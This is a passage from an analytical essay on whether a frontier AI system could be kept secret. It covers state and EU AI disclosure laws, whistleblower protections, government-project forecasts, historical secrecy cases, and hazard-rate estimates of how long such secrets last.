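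The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds and also keeps the summaries from the public. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its starting date as 1 January 2027, so it was not yet in force in December 2026. It is stricter than California's law in a few ways. The state office must approve any schedule other than every three months, and companies must report a serious incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The office may also pass the summaries to other parts of government.

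New York will also bar large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement naming the company, its main owners and its contacts. Officials would learn from it that a developer existed, but the law does not require the statement to list the developer's models.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), says the audits will be annual from January 2028. A company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires the company's published framework to cover risks from internal use, so an audit might reveal that the company had broken its own rules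 for internal models. But the auditor checks compliance with the law, so a company could pass without the public learning how capable its best model was. Companies must also send the state regular summaries about internal use, but according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, these are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and the Commission publishes a list of such models. In principle, this could expose a model before training finished.

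It is much less clear that the EU law covers a model used only internally. Most of its duties apply when a company puts a model on the European market, and it exempts research and development before then. Its introductory notes suggest that purely internal use is not covered if it isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A model that runs part of a company's public service might therefore be covered, while one that only does AI research probably would not. Pistillo's memo on internal deployment sets out arguments on both sides. The law also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not expose a European government's secret project.

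If companies keep new capabilities to themselves for three to nine months, as Kokotajlo guesses, California could receive one to three sets of summaries about a model before the public heard of it. This differs from earlier secret projects, whose managers could often choose which officials to tell. But California's officials can't warn the public about a particular model just because they find a summary alarming.

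### Employees, outside evaluators and the White House accord

California also protects employees who report dangers if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection when they narrowed the bill. A researcher who only trains models would have to rely on the state's older, more general whistleblower law.

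The new protection does not cover talking to a journalist, so the Anthropic and OpenAI employees who spoke to Axios in November 2026 could not have relied on it, even if their fears were reasonable.

Davis Wright Tremaine reports that New York's act has no whistleblower provisions. California's SB 53 requires companies to offer an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors. Illinois has the same requirements, so the firm seems wrong to cite them as evidence that Illinois goes further than California. Europe's whistleblower directive gives more protection to people who go public, covering them if they have already reported a breach and nobody has acted properly, or if there is an imminent danger to the public.

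Outside evaluators could learn more than officials do. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could use an internal model and talk to the people who built it, so the company would find it difficult to hide the model's capability from the evaluator. How much the public learned would depend on the evaluator's contract. If the company could veto publication, the evaluator could know about the capability but be unable to publish it.

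At the end of the same month, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. An external auditor makes it harder for a chief executive to hide a project from the company's board, but the public may still not learn about the project.

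### Laws that enforce secrecy

The American government can classify information only if it owns or controls the information or had somebody produce it. A company's privately funded AI research is therefore not normally classified, however dangerous it is. If the company does the work under a government contract, the government can classify it, and employees who reveal it may go to prison.

Atomic energy is an exception. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their material from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if they have never worked for the government. Lawyers call this information "born secret". In 1979 a federal judge used the law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together largely from public sources. The government dropped the case after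 other people published similar information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the doctrine is constitutional.

No American law makes AI research "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it is created, as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did for nuclear weapon designs. Congress could pass such a law, but it would be much harder to apply, because thousands of companies and universities work on AI, while few people outside government had any use for bomb designs in 1946. If an AI worked out a bomb design, the design would presumably be restricted information, but that restriction would not cover the AI's existence.

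Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can also withhold a patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret if a defence agency thinks publication would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it. Roughly 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, according to figures collected by the Federation of American Scientists. Most concerned inventions that the government had supported, and many were renewals of old orders. These orders would do little to hide a general AI system, because they depend on a patent application and AI companies usually protect training methods as trade secrets instead.

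Private contracts probably do more to keep AI employees quiet. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI abandoned the practice after the report. Employees are still bound by ordinary confidentiality agreements and may be sued for breaking them. Federal law, like California's, protects reports to the government. It covers a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime or other violation.

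### Would the government run the project?

A government project could classify its work and so legally hide much more than a company can. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, and it does not count lawful federal activity as a source of catastrophic risk. Whether a general AI system could be kept secret therefore depends partly on how likely a government project is.

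The main reason to expect a government project is competition with China. If Chinese AI seemed close to overtaking American AI, US officials might not trust private companies to protect the technology or develop its military uses quickly enough. A congressional commission on China called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that year that some form of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028.

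However, governments did not take over electricity or computing, although both are very important in war. Military suppliers usually combine widely available technology with a few secret steps at the end. Nuclear weapons are unusual because governments control so much of the supply chain. If AI is more like electricity than nuclear weapons, a government can buy it from companies and keep only its own applications secret. Government laboratories are also far behind the leading companies in chips and talent, and Congress may be too slow to fund a project before the companies succeed.

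*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop in which participants made numerical estimates on this question. Of the 26 people invited, 11 took part, six of them professional forecasters and five of them experts on American AI policy. They first made estimates alone, then discussed one another's reasons and some data on past technologies, and then made final estimates without having to agree.

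The organisers asked about the first AI system that would make AI research ten times faster. In principle, one could test this by giving some teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the new system, then having judges compare their work without knowing which teams had used it. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop development and also acquired the resulting system. Participants had to assume that the first such system would appear in the United States by the end of 2035.

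They gave a government-led project a 34% chance on average. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. The table breaks the total down by the form the project might take.

| Form of project | Chance | An obstacle that participants mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| A consortium of several laboratories | 14% | Rival companies may not work well together |
| One private contractor | 9% | The government may not want to pick a winner |
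| A government laboratory | 4% | These laboratories lack chips and talent |
| Nationalisation of a company partway through | 4% | Staff might resign in protest |
| Legal compulsion of a company | 3% | Companies are already trying to build the system |

The participants were very unsure. Their 90% intervals ran from 11% to 61% on average, and discussion hardly changed their minds. In historical data on 35 American innovations, governments led 78% of megaprojects but only 23% of past AI developments. Giving all five categories in the data equal weight produced an estimate of 59%, higher than the participants' own. The AI category is probably the most relevant, because private companies already have the staff and equipment, so the participants were right to stay well below 59%. The forecasting site Metaculus gave 13% at the time, for a somewhat different question.

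A government-led project would not have to be secret. The moon landings were government-led and were shown on television. A project controlled by the military or an intelligence agency would be the most likely to be classified. On average, participants gave a 46% chance that one of them would control a government-led project. Multiplying this by the average chance they gave of government leadership puts the chance of a military or intelligence project at about 16%.

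The chance that the government would enforce secrecy at some stage is probably higher, because the workshop's definition excludes cases in which a company builds the system and the government then takes it over. Three participants thought such a takeover more likely than a government-led project. By the time of the takeover, the company's staff, and perhaps its investors and competitors, would already know about the system. Classification could only stop them from telling others.

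## From past cases to an estimate

The past cases are too few and too different from one another to give a reliable probability that a general AI system could be kept secret. But they can rule out some confident claims that it could or could not, and simple arithmetic shows which assumptions affect the estimate most.

### The cases side by side

The table counts time from the earliest known start of each secret. "Rivals" means the competitors or foreign states that the holder most wanted to keep the secret from.

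| Case | Holder | People involved | Hidden from rivals | Hidden from the public | What ended the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | State at war | About 485,000, most unaware of its purpose | Up to 8 months | About 3 years | Spies, then the bomb |
| Ultra | State at war | About 10,000 | From Germany, for the whole war | About 35 years | A spy, then a memoir |
| Soviet germ weapons | State | 65,000 | About 7 years until strong suspicion, 16 until a defector spoke | About 19 years until Russia admitted it | An accident, then a defector |
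| GCHQ's cryptography | State agency | Few | No known leak | At least 23 years | Disclosure |
| F-117 | State and contractor | Not known | Not known | Over 7 years | Disclosure, after much speculation |
| Dimona | State | Not known | About 2.5 years | Under 3 years | Talk, then photographs |
| Al Kibar | State | Not known | About 6 years | About 7 years | Photographs from inside |
| Yongbyon centrifuges | State | Not known | 19 months | 19 months | Disclosure |
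| PRISM | State agency | Perhaps hundreds | Not known | 6 years | An insider with documents |
| Volkswagen's software | Company | Staff of at least two firms | Not known | Over 6 years | Outside tests |
| Renaissance's methods | Company | Not known | Possibly leaked before 2007 | Still secret | Nothing so far |
| iPhone | Company | A small team | Not known | Just over 2 years | Disclosure |
| GPT-4 | Company | Not known | Not known | Rumours at once, confirmation after 7 months | Talk, then disclosure |
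| Claude Mythos | Company | Not known | Not known | 30 days | Accidental publication |
| Fermat proof | Individual | Wiles and two others | 7 years | 7 years | Disclosure |
| Obstetric forceps | Family | A few at a time | About a century | About a century | Not clear |

The number of people involved is a poor guide to how long these secrets lasted. The Soviet germ weapons programme had far more staff than Apple's phone project and stayed hidden much longer. Extra people may still add risk, because the two projects also differed in other ways. The Soviet Union could punish anyone who talked, and Apple always meant to reveal its phone.

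The column for rivals has the most gaps. Rivals that learn a secret usually keep quiet, so they probably knew about some of these projects earlier than anyone has recorded.

### Secrets missing from the record

Any list of known secrets leaves out those that nobody ever found and most of the ordinary ones. People remember the Manhattan Project because it was enormous and produced the atomic bomb, and the forceps because the secret lasted so long. Few people would remember a factory process that stayed secret for eight months and then appeared in a trade magazine. The table therefore probably has too many extreme cases.

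Economists have the same problem with cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, modelled how closely discovered cartels resemble the rest. In their model, a cartel can collapse by itself or be discovered by the authorities. If every cartel faces the same yearly chances of collapse and discovery, the discovered ones last as long on average as all cartels, because a cartel's age doesn't affect its chance of being discovered.

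Known cases mislead when cartels differ in how likely they are to be discovered or to collapse. Cartels that are easy to discover turn up more often and sooner, which makes cartels in general look shorter-lived than they are. The least stable cartels often collapse before anyone finds them, which has the opposite effect. The error was under 20% in most of the simulations, though it reached about 34% in one. It could be much larger for technical secrets, which may vary much more than cartels. Leak rates per person differed by a factor of 60 across Grimes's three cases.

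We can also infer very little about the number of undiscovered secrets from how long the known ones lasted. Earlier studies estimated from American cases that a cartel had a 13–17% chance of being caught each year. Harrington and Wei point out that this is the chance of a cartel ending for any reason. The figure is consistent with the authorities catching almost every cartel, but also with nearly all of them collapsing unnoticed.

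Estimating the number of hidden cases requires an event that exposes a whole group to scrutiny. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001. About a fifth of large American public companies had used the firm, and all of them suddenly had new auditors and suspicious investors. If fraud was equally common at other companies, the difference in how much came to light shows how much people normally miss. The paper's best estimate was that people normally detect only a third of corporate frauds, with a 95% interval of 24% to 45%. The true share could be lower, since even the extra scrutiny must have missed some.

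There is no strong reason to think that technical secrets go undetected as often as accounting fraud. If they did, there would be two undetected secrets for each one in the record. A comparable test for AI would have outside evaluators examine every internal model at several companies, then count how many the public had already heard of.

### Secrets that had not yet come out

Some known cases are censored, meaning that nobody had uncovered the secret when observation ended. North Korea's centrifuge hall is one, because North Korea revealed it before any foreign service is known to have found it. The secret had lasted 19 months by then, but nobody knows how long it would have lasted otherwise.

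A survival curve can use these cases without assuming how they would have ended. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, starts at 100% and, each time a secret comes out, multiplies the current figure by the share of the remaining secrets that stayed secret. A censored case counts among the remaining secrets until observation ends, then drops out without lowering the curve.

The next table applies this to five cases in which a state hid something from the foreign government it most wanted to deceive.

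| Years | Event | Secrets remaining just before | Chance of lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Soviet officials learn of the American bomb work | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 1.6 | North Korea shows its centrifuges (censored) | 4 | 80% |
| 2.5 | The United States learns of Dimona | 3 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 5.8 | The war with Germany ends with Ultra still secret (censored) | 2 | 53% |
| 6.0 | The United States identifies Al Kibar | 1 | 53% × 0 = 0% |

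The curve gives a 53% chance of a secret lasting three years. Leaving out the two censored cases would give 33%, and treating them as exposures would give 40%.

With only five cases, the curve's final drop to zero depends on one imprecise date. Construction at Al Kibar began sometime in 2001. If the Americans identified it after 5.5 years instead of 6, the curve would still have included two secrets at that point, and it would have fallen to 27% instead of zero.

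A simpler summary is the three exposures divided by the cases' combined 16.6 years of secrecy, or 0.18 exposures a year. If this rate is constant, the 95% interval is about 0.04 to 0.53.

Neither method can correct for secrets that nobody has found, because a case must be known before it can count as censored. Both also assume that censored secrets faced the same risk of exposure as the others. If North Korea revealed its hall partly because it expected somebody to find it soon, the curve overstates how long secrets last. Wartime codebreaking is also a poor model of an AI company, and no formula can correct for that.

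### Adding up the channels

A secret project stays hidden only if every channel of exposure fails. Suppose people talk at a rate of h₁ exposing events a year, sites and purchases give the project away at h₂, and use of the system does so at h₃. If the rates are constant and the channels are independent, the chance of remaining hidden to time t is:

S(t) = exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + h₃)t)

Allison and Herzog use the same kind of arithmetic for nuclear weapons. In their worst case, they expect 1.44 undetected attempts over ten years, which gives a 76% chance of at least one (1 − exp(−1.44)).

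As an illustration, suppose the yearly rates are 1.0 for talk, 0.2 for sites and 0.5 for use. The rate for talk represents a company whose staff expose the secret about once a year on average. The rate for sites is low because a known data centre can hide secret training. The total is 1.7 a year, so the chance of remaining hidden is 43% after six months and 18% after a year. Half of such secrets would last less than five months.

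The table shows the chance of remaining hidden after a year when one rate changes and the other two stay the same.

| Channel | Rate halved | Rate reduced to zero | Rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk | 30% | 50% | 7% |
| Use | 23% | 30% | 11% |
| Sites | 20% | 22% | 15% |

Talk matters most because it has the highest assumed rate. A company that started with these rates would gain more from halving the rate for talk than from hiding its buildings perfectly. For a state that builds a new site under a treaty with inspections, the ranking could easily be different.

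The channels are probably not independent. A frightening incident can make employees more willing to talk, and a leak can make outsiders look again at old satellite pictures. The rates are also uncertain. Suppose the total rate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2.9 per year, which still averages 1.7. The chance of remaining hidden is then 33% after one year instead of 18%, and 11% after three years instead of 0.6%. Long secrets are more likely than the average rate suggests because some projects may be much more discreet than others.

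### Four situations

The rates in the next table are judgements based on the cases. The ranges are not confidence intervals, and the true values could lie outside them. The rates apply to a holder that is trying to keep the secret, so they exclude voluntary disclosure. "Talk" includes spies and accidental publication.

| Situation | Talk | Sites | Use | Hidden after 6 months | After 1 year | After 3 years |
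|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company hides a model's existence from the public | 1.0–6.0 | 0–0.1 | 0.2–0.9 | 3–55% | Under 1% to 30% | Under 1% to 3% |
| Company hides a model's full capability from the public | 0.3–2.0 | 0 | 0.2–1.0 | 22–78% | 5–61% | Under 1% to 22% |
| State hides a project from foreign intelligence | 0.1–1.0 | 0.05–0.3 | 0.05–0.2 | 47–90% | 22–82% | 1–55% |
| Individual hides a system from everyone | 0.02–0.2 | 0–0.05 | 0.08–0.55 | 67–95% | 45–90% | 9–74% |

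For a company hiding a model's existence, the highest rates add up to 7 a year, so half of such secrets last less than about five weeks. This is close to what happened with Claude Mythos. The lowest rates suit a research model that the company never plans to sell, since such a model needs no marketing staff or launch announcement.

Capability should be easier to hide, because outsiders need convincing evidence as well as a rumour. Neither the early rumours about GPT-4 nor the Axios report of November 2026 supplied that evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise says that a secret internal system's capability is harder to monitor than that of a system outsiders can use. It suggests finding out through spies, unintentional leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international authorities. The site rate is zero because a building shows how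 much computing a company has but not what its model can do.

For a state, the lowest total is 0.2 a year, close to the rate from the five historical cases. The highest is 1.5, which means a project would stay hidden for eight months on average, about as long as the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from the Soviet Union. A modern AI project could well be near the high end, because foreign services already target AI companies. But a state can use a data centre that everybody knows about, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out even a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. A foreign service that finds the project may also remain unsure how capable it is, as the Americans did with Dimona.

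The individual looks most likely to keep the secret, but only because the table only covers a person who already has the system. Few people would know about it, and a copy of an open-weight model could run on 16 chips. The main risk is that using the system would reveal it. That risk is small if the owner trades shares carefully and large if the owner publishes hundreds of proofs. The chance that an individual builds such a system before the companies do is separate and probably much lower.

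### Bostrom and the forecasters

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) asks whether governments would notice a project about to produce an AI far more intelligent than people, but gives no probability. Bostrom thought intelligence agencies were not looking very hard at the time, but would probably look harder once prestigious scientists believed such an AI might be close. A government could then nationalise any project that made enough progress.

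Bostrom thought a government might be able to follow the leading project by watching only the few groups with the most resources, but to stop every project it would have to watch many small groups and individuals. He thought this would be hard because AI research needed only a personal computer, though most capable researchers leave a trail of papers, degrees and forum posts. A project designed to be secret from the start could pose as ordinary software development, and only skilled people reading its code would recognize its purpose. He concluded that a complete intelligence failure was possible, especially if the breakthrough came before the subject was prominent.

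Some of this is out of date, because frontier training now takes far more computing power than a personal computer has, and AI is one of the most prominent subjects in 2026. Both changes make it less likely that a government would overlook a leading project. His point about cover holds up better, because secret training in a known data centre looks like ordinary business.

In *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, Carrigan (2023) calls Bostrom's view politically naive, partly because it treats technology companies as separate from the national security system. If the two are already closely connected, a company will find it harder to hide a model from its own government. But we can infer little from that connection about what the public would learn.

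Published numbers are scarce. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the size of the risk from secret AI projects among its open research questions. On the forecasting site Metaculus, users answering *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known* estimated how many hours will pass between the system coming online and the public learning of it, as judged by historians 50 years later. Around November 2024, the median of 60 forecasters was 1,207 hours, or 50 days. The middle half of the forecast ran from 9 days to a little over seven months, and forecasters gave a 17% chance of more than 10,000 hours, or about 14 months.

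The median is shorter than the AI Futures Project's guess of three to nine months between a new capability and its announcement. But the question covers voluntary announcements as well as failed secrets, and historians might date the system to before its developer recognised what it was. The long tail is more informative than the median. If exposure happened at one known rate with a median of 50 days, only about 0.3% of secrets would last 14 months. The forecasters gave a far higher figure, which makes sense if they were unsure of the rate.

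### If the project is short

Duration matters as much as the exposure rate, because the formula multiplies the two. At the illustrative total rate of 1.7 a year, a project has an 87% chance of staying hidden for one month and a 65% chance for three months. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* similarly argues that if AI systems doing AI research could produce an extremely powerful successor within a few months, a company might plausibly do all of this work in secret. AI Futures Project adds that the work could involve fewer people than earlier secret projects at Google, such as Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and Maven, which analysed drone footage for the Pentagon.

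The delay between a leak and exposure also helps a short project. If outsiders take time d to understand and believe a leak, the chance of staying hidden until a later time t becomes exp(−h(t − d)), where h is the total rate. A two-month delay raises a three-month project's chance from 65% to 87%, but a two-year project's chance only from 3% to 4%. Delays of this length are realistic, since Australia learned of the Medicare break-in almost three months after it happened.

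Baker notes that the older nuclear inspection system repeatedly missed secret sites, but that the weapons programmes behind them were discovered by other countries or abandoned before they produced a weapon. Making the nuclear material took years, so there was time for this to happen even after inspectors had missed a site. If AI progress becomes fast enough, a secret project may finish before investigators have another chance to find it.

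A secret also only has to last until its holder has gained what it wanted. Bostrom compared six military and space technologies and found that the second country succeeded between 1 and 60 months after the first. If a system could improve itself greatly within weeks, even a one-month lead might be enough, and a leak two months later would make little difference.

But a faster project may also leak faster. Employees who watch a system improve every week have more reason to be frightened, and the system may do more things that outsiders can notice. If the rate of leaks tripled, the three-month project would have only a 40% chance of staying hidden, slightly worse than six months at the original rate. A state might also need years to gather chips and staff in secret before the short phase began, and the risk of exposure would grow during that time. A large AI company could do most of that preparation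 openly.
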